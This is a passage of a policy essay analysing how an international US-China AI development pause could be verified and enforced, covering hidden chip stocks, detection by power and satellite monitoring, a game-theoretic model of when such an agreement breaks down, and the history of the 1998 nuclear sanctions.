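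Several other figures in circulation seem inconsistent because they measure different things. The 1.5% in Astral Codex Ten is slightly above the top of that range and is best read as a worst case, since the post uses it to illustrate China cheating as much as it can. In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, the covert project has about 500,000 H100e. A reader gave the model's median as 1.5 million, but one of the scenario's authors replied that this was "before accounting for detection". The scenario has about 200 million H100e in the world at the start of 2029, ten times the stock in May 2026, so the 80% interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million. The 500,000 and 1.5 million figures both fall within that interval, at 0.25% and 0.75% of the world total.

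These percentages are low because the team thinks governments could find nearly everything else. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare, and governments would find much of the rest through customer records from chip designers and factories.

Chip smuggling offers a rough check on whether hiding half a million H100e is realistic. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's.

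Epoch AI reached this figure using two methods. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege that almost 300,000 H100e were diverted or went missing, most of them in two cases. Epoch AI then assumes, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, that only about a quarter of all diversion has been discovered, though it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. This gives a median of 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells, which gives a median of 700,000. The two estimates are fairly close, but both depend on guesses about activity that nobody has observed.

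So smugglers may have moved more chips in about two years than Plan A assumes its covert project would have. But smuggled chips aren't necessarily hidden. Selling them is legal inside China, and dealers advertised them openly enough for journalists to call and ask about prices and volumes. Many are probably now in ordinary commercial data centres, where inspectors could count them if China cooperated. A covert project would have to hide its chips from those inspectors for years. However, China also makes its own AI chips, and a government planning to cheat would have more control over the records of those chips.

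The number might be smaller under the MIRI draft, which would halt growth in AI much earlier. One of its authors has guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e would escape monitoring, and that this number would fall as the chips wore out.

### How long would the work take?

Developers rarely publish how long their training runs last. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* assumes 100 days, which is reasonable for a large run. The figures below show how much computation each hidden stock of chips could do in that time if the chips ran at half their top speed, as in MIRI's estimates. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

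| Hidden stock | Computation in 100 days | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e (low end of the MIRI author's guess) | 4 × 10^25 FLOP | 2 times |
| 500,000 H100e (Plan A's cheating branch) | 2 × 10^27 FLOP | 100 times |
| 660,000 H100e (smuggled to China, Epoch AI's median) | 3 × 10^27 FLOP | 130 times |
| 1.5 million H100e (Plan A's median before detection) | 6 × 10^27 FLOP | 300 times |

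The larger stocks could train a model that might be well worth having, and do it in a little over three months.

Plan A considers how long a covert project would take to reach a later endpoint, superintelligence, by setting off an intelligence explosion. This involves many experiments as well as large training runs. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that ten times less compute makes the explosion six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

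One of the scenario's authors has said that a covert project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading companies had before the deal. That is roughly one and a half tenfold cuts, so by the same rule the project would be about 14 times slower. In the version of the scenario where nobody slows down, superintelligence arrives about a year after the point in 2030 when Plan A would have taken full effect. At a fourteenth of the speed, that year of progress would take about 14 years, until 2044. One reader worked out the same date from the scenario's charts. Astral Codex Ten likewise puts the covert project's time to superintelligence at more than a decade.

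The estimate ranges from 6 to 22 years across the rule's interval. Tripling the number of chips from 500,000 to 1.5 million would make the project slightly more than twice as fast. The team says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains very uncertain, which seems right because changing one input can shift the estimate by a decade.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog quotes the scenario's conclusion that a covert project has a "less than 10%" chance of both staying hidden and progressing fast enough, and so would not be worth attempting. Elsewhere, one of the scenario's authors gave such a project around a 10% chance of building AI that outperforms the best human experts by 2040 without being detected. The two figures are compatible because building expert-level AI would not be enough to win. The author said that, besides being short of chips, the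 project would have a hard time staying hidden. It also couldn't easily use the legal expert-level models for its research, because the companies running them would monitor their use.

The same author thought the deal had about an even chance of dissolving or badly degrading by 2040, which weakens the conclusion that cheating wouldn't be worthwhile. If the deal is five times as likely to collapse as a covert project is to succeed undetected, a government might run the project mainly to be ahead when the race restarts. The project would only need to avoid discovery until then, not to reach superintelligence.

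The reader who quoted the "less than 10%" figure raised a different objection: slowing the United States down could be a goal in itself, so China would win by signing the deal and cheating even if its secret project achieved nothing. But China would get the slowdown just by signing, and cheating would put it at risk, since the United States would presumably speed up again if it found out. The objection is therefore a good reason to expect states to sign in bad faith, but it gives little reason to expect a covert project.

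### Following the chips

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the inspectors' job into watching known chips, tracking new ones, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to become impractical first as violations require less compute.

New chips are relatively easy to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. If inspectors can track every new chip from the factory, a hidden stock can't grow, and they only have to find the chips that went missing before the agreement started. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings.

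Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners, and the rest belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Epoch AI had matched only 15% of the chips to particular data centres, but it was looking only for the biggest ones and had no power to demand anyone's accounts. A government under a treaty should do much better, but a gap of hundreds of thousands of chips or more is about the size of the covert project in Plan A.

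Trade records can also reveal shipments of restricted chips. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, a tiny fraction of what Epoch AI thinks got through.

### Power, heat and buildings

A state could use chips it had already declared instead of hiding any, but this looks like the easiest kind of violation to catch. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a test that checks a data centre's electricity use for signs of training and catches most disguised runs within a day. The best disguise in the study still went undetected after a day about one time in seven, but it needed 93% more computation to produce an equally good model. A 100-day run would then take 193 days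 on the same chips, with its electricity use monitored throughout.

Scher and Thiergart were more pessimistic in 2024, when they thought it would be hard to identify training from power measurements alone if a government was trying to conceal it. The newer result is encouraging, but a well-funded state might disguise training better than a few researchers did. The method also works only where inspectors have already installed a meter.

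Hidden sites are detectable mainly by their size and heat. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that big data centres need enormous chillers, which show up clearly in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts (MW), or around 10,000 H100s. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, draws 1,246 MW and has 1.475 million H100e, according to Epoch AI. At that ratio, 500,000 H100e would draw about 420 MW, which would be very hard to hide at a single site. Keeping every site below the 10 MW limit would require more than 40 sites, each with its own staff, equipment suppliers and power connections.

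Outsiders do overlook quite large sites. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that it might miss many data centres below 100 MW, which could add up to a lot of compute. Those are legal sites in the United States whose owners mostly aren't trying to deceive anyone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining satellite and infrared images with visits to suspicious places and records from companies that supply data centres with specialised equipment. It adds that these methods would struggle to detect sites that are underwater or otherwise well concealed.

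MIRI also simulated training spread over a large number of very small sites. It decided that its draft treaty defined a cluster too narrowly, and in April 2026 it changed the definition to count a cluster's memory as well as its speed. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), this change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model this way and means the violator needs five times as many sites. Technicians would have to visit each of the tens of thousands of sites. American or Chinese inspectors could turn up at any site they suspected, and one discovery might lead them to the others. MIRI thinks it very unlikely that anyone could keep such an operation secret, which is easy to believe for a network that size.

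### People who might talk

Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well, and these need no new technology. The MIRI draft would protect and reward researchers who reported a secret project. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) selects 28 promising ways to check whether researchers are obeying limits on their work, and groups those aimed at covert projects separately.

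The parties could also track where AI researchers work. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only the two from MIRI include this. The idea seems neglected, given how few people there are to follow. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and thinks a few hundred of them matter most. Somebody would probably ask why if fifty well-known researchers stopped publishing and moved to the same remote town.

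The Soviet biological weapons programme is a reason not to rely on leaks. If it had an average of 20,000 staff during the 15 years before Vladimir Pasechnik defected, there was one defection of that importance in 300,000 person-years of secret work. At the same rate, an AI project with 2,000 staff would have about a 6% chance of a comparable leak in a decade, since it would accumulate 20,000 person-years. The real chance should be higher, because AI researchers have more contact with foreign colleagues than Soviet weapons scientists did, and some of them might think the project could kill everyone. But China or the United States could protect a covert project with the same kind of security as its nuclear weapons, and a whistleblower programme is of little use to staff who can't leave the site.

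Spies and intercepted messages could fill some of the gaps, as they did with Libya's centrifuges. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without the other side's cooperation. Their current ability to do this isn't publicly known.

### How long would discovery take?

The one-day result for power monitoring is unusual because it gives a time, and it applies only to declared sites. The available evidence about hidden sites is indirect.

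*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) counts discoveries of secret nuclear programmes from 1991 to 2024 and gets a rate of 0.11 a year, or about one every nine years. Leaving out Iraq and North Korea, whose programmes began before 1991, lowers the rate to 0.06. The rate depends on how many states start programmes, so it doesn't measure how long each one stayed hidden. Individual cases are more useful for that. Iraq enriched uranium in secret for most of the 1980s, and Western governments took about 15 years to learn the scale of the Soviet biological programme. The C4ADS findings came out between nine months and three and a half years after the shipments, though governments may have known about some of them sooner.

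If discovery were the only thing that could go wrong, Plan A's 10% chance of surviving from 2030 to 2040 would correspond to an average of a little over four years before anyone noticed. Some of the failures in the model come from slow progress, so the average must be longer than that.

With a constant rate of discovery, these are the chances of staying hidden long enough:

| Average time to discovery | One 100-day run | The run and a year's preparation | A ten-year project |
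|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 76% | 28% | Below 0.1% |
| 4 years | 93% | 73% | 8% |
| 10 years | 97% | 88% | 37% |
| 15 years | 98% | 92% | 51% |

A single run would probably succeed unless the parties usually found hidden projects within about a year, while a ten-year project would probably fail unless they were as slow to find it as Western governments were with the Soviet Union. In the invented example with moderate penalties, cheating was worthwhile if the state had a better than 44% chance of finishing. A single run's chance is above 44% in every row of the table if the chips are already in place, and in all but the first row if the state needs a year to prepare. The ten-year project's chance is above 44% only in the last row.

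The parties would search hardest for covert projects while they were first registering chips, and again whenever they got better tools. One of Plan A's authors expects them to be very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, thanks to lie detectors and AI systems that can audit a site without revealing its secrets. Both would first have to be invented or greatly improved. Without them, the author still thinks the parties would very likely find a project of 500,000 H100e, but is less sure.

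### Better algorithms

The estimate of more than a decade could be much too long if training methods keep improving. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, the figure used in the MIRI draft, a project with a thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal could match the abilities those companies had then after just over three years. With a tenfold annual improvement, this would take a year and a half. If better methods cut a ten-year project to three years, its chance of staying hidden would rise from 8% to 47% in the row where discovery takes four years on average.

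Plan A requires companies to publish their research, so a covert project would learn of every algorithmic improvement the legal projects made. One of the scenario's co-authors wrote in the comments on the AI Futures Project's post, "Algorithms diffuse to covert projects, but compute doesn't". The plan is therefore designed to get most of its progress from larger training runs, and from methods that only work on huge numbers of chips and would be useless to a small project. The team lists as subjects for further research how much limiting large experiments would slow the discovery of new methods, and how to reward companies for methods that only work at scale. MIRI's researchers cite early evidence that about two-thirds of recent innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide, which suggests that limits on chips would not affect most of this work.

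Another reader pointed out that a human brain may do the equivalent of about a petaFLOP (10^15 operations) per second, roughly as much as one H100. If so, 1.5 million H100e would have the raw capacity of more than a million brains, and a covert project that discovered how to learn as efficiently as people do would have plenty of chips. One of Plan A's authors replied to a similar worry that researchers have long tried to imitate the brain without success, and that sudden improvements of this size are rare. That argument is fair for any particular year but weaker over a decade in which millions of expert-level AI systems are working on research.

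### A head start

A covert project could start from an existing model. Companies have already released the weights of strong models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and anyone who has a copy can continue training it. A stock of 500,000 H100e would reach the MIRI draft's limit on further training, 10^23 FLOP, in about seven minutes. The project could also try to copy the abilities of stronger legal models by training on their outputs, or steal their weights. Plan A assumes that the two countries quickly become confident that they can prevent theft, and that they resume scaling in January 2030. It says the halt could last longer if they didn't become confident, but it relies on them doing so eventually.

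The project would therefore start close to the level of the best public models, and its early runs could be the short ones in the table. But it couldn't copy the compute that legal projects would use to pull ahead under Plan A.

### Equipment that doesn't exist yet

Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that the vast majority of the verification methods they examined needed years of research before anyone could use them. One of the more promising was a tamper-resistant processor that could be added to existing chips to check what those chips were doing. They thought one version might take less than two years to design and test. In July 2026 Astral Codex Ten estimated that the equipment for Plan A was one to two years away. Money doesn't seem to be the obstacle, since Rodriguez and Cox report that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price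 of a new data centre.

If governments made a deal sooner, they could send inspectors to count chips, install cameras and switch off anything they couldn't monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as a reliable last resort for known sites. It would be expensive, and it wouldn't affect chips the inspectors hadn't found.

A state that meant to cheat would start hiding those chips before it signed anything, so Plan A's model gives it a year's head start. The AI Futures Project asks whether governments or companies could act soon to make covert projects far less viable later. One obvious option is to record where each chip goes, which they could start doing without a treaty.

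## Does the temptation grow while a pause lasts?

The estimates so far mostly treat a secret project's speed as fixed from the day the agreement starts. But a pause in training wouldn't necessarily stop chip production. If compute kept growing, a state that broke the agreement in the third year could move faster than one that broke it in the first, and the other parties would have less time to respond.

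In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, builds a formal model of two countries, one of them six months ahead in AI. They agree to stop making AI more capable but continue their safety research. In the main example, the agreement is worth keeping for about 19 months. After that, enough monitoring to deter a secret advance would cost more than the two countries gain from the agreement.

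The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes the leader 18 months at full speed. The pause begins when the leader reaches automated engineering.

Both countries have good reason to want a pause. In Gan's simulations, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, such as losing control of the AI. A joint pause reduces this to 27% if it lasts 12 months and to 7% if it lasts 24. These figures assume that the first country to finish can make its rival's AI harmless. If the rival's development remains dangerous after the first country finishes, even the 24-month pause leaves a 79% risk.

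If the leader instead pauses alone for 12 months, the risk falls to 29%, but a longer pause would let the follower overtake it. A milder domestic limit, such as a ceiling on monthly risk, makes the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but raises the overall risk to 97%, because it slows the leader late in the process and lets an unrestrained follower catch up when AI is most dangerous.

### Why a halted leader stays ahead

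A follower that is six months behind needs more than six months to catch up after the leader stops. Some of its progress comes from its own research, but some comes from diffusion, which means picking up the leader's methods and imitating its models. Diffusion slows as the gap closes because there is less left to copy.

Suppose the gap is *G*, the follower's own research closes an amount *a* each month, and diffusion closes a share *δ* of whatever gap remains. If the leader halts, the follower catches up after

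*T* = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ* months.

For example, suppose the follower starts 100 points behind. Each month, its own research closes 3.4 points and diffusion closes 13.3% of the remaining gap. The follower therefore starts out covering 16.7 points a month, which puts it six months behind a leader moving at the same speed. Once the leader halts, the follower closes the first half of the gap in just under four months. The second half takes another eight months because by then there is only half as much to copy. Catching up takes 12 months in total, twice the original lead.

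Gan took the 12 months from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead of China and that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. Diffusion's share of the follower's progress is inferred from those two estimates, since nobody has measured it directly. In the simple formula, a four-month lead would mean that diffusion provides 94% of that progress, and an eight-month lead would mean 58%. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the lead at around seven months, which would imply about 70%. The main example uses a more complicated formula, in which better AI also speeds up research, and gets 81%.

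### Why the response window shrinks

Compute doubles every six months in the model, whether or not there is a pause. Quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research, so a country's research capacity doubles every year. While both countries comply, neither uses this capacity to improve its AI, and the gap between them stays the same. But the later the follower starts cheating, the more compute it has.

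The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 at month 12 and 5.7 at month 24. Its research capacity has quadrupled by month 24, but its catch-up time has only about halved, because extra chips don't help it copy faster.

The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own development. This window can shrink during a pause, so inspections that were fast enough at first can become too slow. Suppose that detecting a breakout within a year would have been fast enough at the start. If the follower breaks out at month 12 and inspectors discover it ten months later, they have met that standard, but the follower has already been ahead for more than a month.

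This differs from the power shifts in Powell's work on preventive war, where one side visibly grows stronger. During a pause, the time both governments have to respond to a violation could keep shrinking even if neither had gained on the other since the agreement began.

### The price of deterrence

To find out when this breaks the agreement, Gan assigns each country a value of 1 for surviving and 4 for full strategic control. The two countries split control equally if both pause or both race. Gan then subtracts 0.8 for development and 0.2 for pausing.

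| What a country does | Value without a catastrophe | Chance of avoiding one | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses, and so does its rival (cooperation) | 3 | 90% | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Advances while its rival waits (breakout) | 5 | 80% | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Advances, and so does its rival (race) | 3 | 60% | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waits while its rival advances | 1 | 80% | 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the rival does, a country gets more by advancing, so without monitoring both advance and get 1.0 each, less than the 2.5 each would get if both paused.

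Monitoring changes this by giving the rival a chance to respond. If inspectors discover a breakout within the response window, the rival restarts its own development and the cheat gets the race payoff of 1.0. There is no other penalty. Let *q* be the chance of discovery in time. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

2.5 ≥ 3.2 × (1 − *q*) + 1.0 × *q*,

so *q* has to be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

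If inspectors discover violations at an average rate of *m* per month, the chance that they find a breakout within *w* months is 1 − exp(−*mw*). For that chance to reach 32%, *mw* must be at least 0.383. With a 12-month window, *m* must be at least 0.032, so inspectors can take no more than about 31 months on average to discover a violation.

That is surprisingly little monitoring, and a breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. This level deters a breakout only because cooperation is worth most of what a successful breakout would bring. A government that had misjudged its rival's values might find it alarming. To keep the chance of a successful breakout below 10%, the two countries would need six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, which would cost more than three times what each gains from cooperating.

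Each country gets 2.5 from cooperating instead of 1.0, so it will accept a monitoring cost of up to 1.5. Gan sets that cost at 27*m* for each country, so neither will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or 0.056. Deterrence needs an *m* of 0.383/*w*, where *w* is the window in months. The highest acceptable *m* is just enough when the window is 6.89 months, and the follower's catch-up time falls to that length at month 18.9.

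| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Discoveries per month needed to deter | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 24, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but it would leave each country with 0.70. Both could get 1.0 by racing, so they would rather abandon the agreement. Even before month 18.9, the model shows only that an agreement could hold, because both countries will still race if each expects the other to.

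### What moves the date

The date is sensitive to several of Gan's assumptions:

| Change to the main example | Last month at which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
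| Full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |

A slow restart is worrying because a two-month delay shortens the agreement by eight months, and governments may well need a couple of months to agree on what inspectors have found and decide what to do.

The planned end of the pause also matters. The example assumes a 36-month pause, so a follower that starts cheating after month 31.8 couldn't catch up before the leader restarts on schedule. A breakout is then less attractive, but a known end date creates other problems. Finke points out that developers who are confident an agreement won't be renewed can use the remaining time to prepare to speed up.

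When rivals are more evenly matched, they have less time to respond to cheating. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader can rely on its own research, which doesn't slow as the gap closes. If it cheated at the start of the pause, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. In the main example, the countries wouldn't pay for that much monitoring, but they would if it cost half as much.

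If the two countries are exactly level, any secret progress puts the cheat ahead immediately. No monitoring could deter cheating if any lead were decisive, so Gan considers how large a lead the cheat would need. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, an agreement can't hold at all. If the cheat needs 12 months' worth, the agreement can hold until month 12.4, and if the cheat needs 18, until month 22.8.

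The leader might also cheat. The main example gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond, which is generous because the leader's compute is growing too. Letting that window shrink can also bring the agreement's end forward to month 12.4. If the leader expected to get 55% of the control in a race instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the agreement could hold only until month 10.8.

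Shared safety research would reduce the temptation to cheat. Without an agreement, the follower in the model learns about safety half as fast as the leader. An agreement could require both countries to do the same safety research and check that they did. In the simulations, this lowers the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Applying the same proportional reduction to the 10% risk in the game raises the cooperation payoff from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting, both countries will pay more for monitoring, and a window of 5.4 months is enough. The follower could catch up just as quickly, but the agreement could hold for more than six extra months. The research requirement would be worthwhile unless checking compliance raised the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

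Better security would also help by making the leader harder to copy. Halving the rate of diffusion would lengthen the initial catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter would lengthen it to 13.5 months.

### When nobody believes the threat to restart

Monitoring deters a breakout only if the other country would act on what it learned. In the main example it would, because its payoff is 1.0 if it restarts and 0.6 if it waits. But the game's risks are much milder than those in Gan's simulations, where racing from the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe.

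At that level of danger, restarting is a bad choice. The leader would regain half of the strategic control, worth 2, but would have only a 20% chance of surviving, so the expected gain is 0.4. That is less than the extra 0.6 that development costs compared with pausing, even before counting the added danger. The leader would rather wait and hope that the follower's AI turns out to be safe. A follower that understood this could cheat without fear of a response, even if monitoring improved.

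Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and after 6.1 months the threat to restart becomes believable. The agreement can then hold until month 10.4. If full-speed development by the leader carried a 25% risk instead of 75%, the threat would be believable from the first day, but avoiding a race would be worth so little that the countries would stop paying for monitoring almost immediately. If monitoring cost half as much, they would keep paying until month 5.3.

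The model probably exaggerates the problem of a threat that isn't credible, because the leader chooses only once between restarting and waiting. A leader that discovered a breakout in month two could do four more months of safety research and restart while still ahead. It could also attack the violator's chips, which would risk a war but wouldn't add another dangerous AI project.

Danger should also deter the follower. With the original payoffs, if a country thought an unanswered breakout had more than about a 34% chance of ending in catastrophe, it would prefer to comply even without monitoring. The worst case for the agreement is one where fear of catastrophe keeps the leader from restarting but isn't strong enough to make the follower stop.

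### How seriously to take month 18.9

The date shouldn't be read as a forecast. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The simulations also use the 18 months of full-speed development and the 75% risk, which the AI Futures Project gave "for the sake of example" in proposals its team put together in under a week. The cost of monitoring leaves out the military risk of letting a rival look inside one's data centres, which could make governments less willing to accept monitoring. Allowing repeated renewals might make them more willing, since each government would have future cooperation to lose.

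The conclusion that the window shrinks is more robust than the date. It follows from two assumptions, that compute keeps growing and that a cheater can use it, and it holds in every version of the example that has a window at all.

However, the follower may not gain much by getting ahead. Suppose it breaks out at the start of the pause and the leader does nothing for the full 36 months. The follower overtakes after a year, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6, because once the follower is ahead it has nobody to copy and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace. A follower that needed to reach the most advanced AI first would therefore have little reason to cheat. The breakout is decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for instance to disable the leader's data centres with cyberattacks, and it would have about two years to try.

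In the model, the cheating follower can also use its whole AI programme, including chips added during the pause. That fits a government that suddenly misuses its declared data centres better than one that trains a model on hidden chips. In Plan A, China has about 8% of the world's compute before the deal, according to Forethought, so a covert project with 500,000 H100e would have roughly a thirtieth of China's chips. In the simple catch-up formula, this would lengthen the catch-up time from 12 months to about two years. Tracking new chips from the factory would also stop the hidden stock from growing, so growth in hidden chips wouldn't shorten the catch-up time.

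Plan A's long pause, from 2035 to 2040, also starts when AI is already at about the level of the best human experts, near the point where Gan's model ends. By then, compute grows by a factor of only about 1.3 to 2 a year, while in the model it quadruples every year. Compute grows almost ninefold in the first 18.9 months of the example, but the same growth would take nearly five years at the middle of Plan A's range. This suggests that the agreement might just last for the whole pause.

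But the United States and China would be more evenly matched by then, because Plan A makes algorithms public and lets China catch up on much of the compute. If a decisive lead takes 12 months of full-speed progress, the formula for equal rivals gives a little over two and a half years at Plan A's slower growth, or about half of the planned pause.

### Dry tinder

Tom Davidson raises a related objection to Plan A in an essay for Forethought. Plan A holds back AI software while the world builds far more compute, about 100 times as much by 2033 and another 100 times by 2040. If the deal broke down, all of that compute would be available for an intelligence explosion. Davidson compares this to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry tinder. At the AI Futures Project's figure of a fivefold speed-up for each tenfold increase in compute, the explosion would go 25 times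 faster in 2033 and about 600 times faster in 2040.

Unused software would also accumulate. The parties to Plan A would decide which published algorithms were too dangerous to use, and a government that broke the deal could start using all of them at once. More countries and companies would also have enough compute to attempt this, so there would be more potential cheats to watch. Each would know that another could get a decisive lead within days, and would be tempted to move first.

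The AI Futures Project accepts that international agreements can create this problem, hence Plan A's threat to destroy the new data centres.

A reader of the Forethought essay doubts that more compute could produce a year of progress in a day. An experiment that takes a week to give results will still take a week, no matter how many chips the researchers own. AI might find ways to avoid many such delays, but it would need to avoid nearly all of them immediately. This is a good reason to doubt the 600-fold figure, although an explosion that took two months instead of a year would still be hard to stop.

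In Gan's model, ten times as much compute makes research only about three times faster, compared with five times faster in the AI Futures Project's figure. If the higher figure is closer to the truth, the response window would probably shrink faster than in the main example.

How worrying this is depends on what would have happened otherwise. Davidson notes that if an intelligence explosion were 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster could hardly make matters worse. If the default risk were only 10%, and a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, piling up chips could do a lot of harm. Davidson leans towards limiting hardware first and letting software improve slowly, but still sympathises with Plan A as a whole.

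Plan A answers that the parties would grow more confident that no covert project existed as their tools for catching cheats improved. In Gan's model, better tools amount to cheaper monitoring. A 17% fall in the cost of monitoring over two years would be enough to keep the agreement going at month 24. If the rivals were equal and a 12-month lead were decisive, the cost would have to fall by 44%. In either case, the cost of monitoring would have to keep falling for as long as compute kept growing.

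This answer is fairly convincing for hidden projects, because their chips would wear out, legal projects would pull further ahead, and inspectors would have years to look for the hidden ones. It is less convincing for declared data centres, which would hold the computing power for a rapid intelligence explosion. Inspectors might notice a prohibited run there within a day or so, but if Davidson is right about how fast an explosion would be in the late 2030s, the violator might need only a few days.

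## Can penalties deter a violation they could not undo?

If inspectors can't stop a prohibited run in time, the other parties have to rely on the threat of punishment. In the earlier invented example, a penalty of 9 or more would have deterred even a state that was certain to finish. Governments could easily write such a penalty into a treaty, but a violator might doubt that they would impose it.

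Sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them, because exporters lose customers and the target may retaliate. While a training run is still going, sanctions might be worth that harm, since the violator could stop. Once the model exists, the violator can keep a copy whatever it promises, so sanctions can't undo the violation. The best remaining reason to punish is to warn the next state, but that benefit is distant and shared by every country, while the exporters complain immediately. Post-war threats to reverse an accomplished change failed in nine cases out of ten, even though everyone could usually see whether the target had complied.

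*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes the problem to its limit by assuming that the first state to build and control AI at human level would dominate its rivals completely. The paper contrasts this with a nuclear first strike. If *V* is the value of winning, *I* the cost of the attempt, *π* the chance that it succeeds and *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails, then a strike is worthwhile only if

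*V* > (*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) / *π*.

If *I* is 1, *D* is 100 and *π* is 10%, the prize has to be worth more than 910. Without fear of retaliation, it only has to be worth more than 10. A model that gave its owner complete dominance would remove that fear and make the treaty's penalties irrelevant. Most violations would give the violator much less power than this, so the other parties could punish them, but they might not continue the punishment.

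### Automatic sanctions after the 1998 nuclear tests

Governments can try to solve this problem by fixing the penalty in advance, so that nobody has to decide afterwards. The United States had such a law, the Glenn amendment, when India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The amendment dates from 1977, and the 1998 tests fell under a version Congress passed in 1994, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Sanctions* (1999). If any state outside the five recognised nuclear powers set off a nuclear device, the president had to end most aid, arms sales and government credit, stop American banks lending to its government, restrict exports of sensitive technology, and oppose loans to it from bodies such as the World Bank.

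India's tests seem to have surprised American intelligence completely, as Cronin (1998) notes in *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response*, but the sanctions came within days. Members of both parties in Congress had demanded them at once, according to the Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat* (2000). Two months later, Congress began to dismantle them.

| Date | What happened |
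|---|---|
| 11 and 13 May 1998 | India carries out five tests; President Clinton announces sanctions on 13 May |
| 28 and 30 May 1998 | Pakistan announces six tests and incurs the same sanctions |
| 14 July 1998 | A new law exempts the financing of food and farm exports for a year |
| October 1998 | Congress lets the president waive most of the sanctions for a year, but not those on military aid and sensitive exports |
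| November 1998 | Clinton eases some of them |
| 1999 | Congress lets the president remove all the rest |
| 22 September 2001 | President Bush decides to remove them |

The farm exemption came first because Pakistan was a large buyer of American wheat. Rennack (2002) reports in *India and Pakistan* that the United States lifted or eased most of the economic sanctions within a few months. Neither India nor Pakistan had given up its bombs when the final decision came, eleven days after the attacks of 11 September, but Washington urgently needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

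The sanctions didn't deter Pakistan either. It tested 15 days after Clinton announced the penalty for India, so it knew what penalty to expect.

The Pressler amendment, an earlier law aimed at Pakistan, had a different weakness, because its automatic penalty depended on what the president was willing to certify. It banned most aid unless the president certified each year that Pakistan had no nuclear device. Presidents kept signing the certificate while they needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, so the ban took effect only in October 1990. By 1995 Congress had exempted most economic aid, the Arms Control Association notes. A capability ceiling like Plan A's would have the same weakness, because someone would have to certify that a model had exceeded it.

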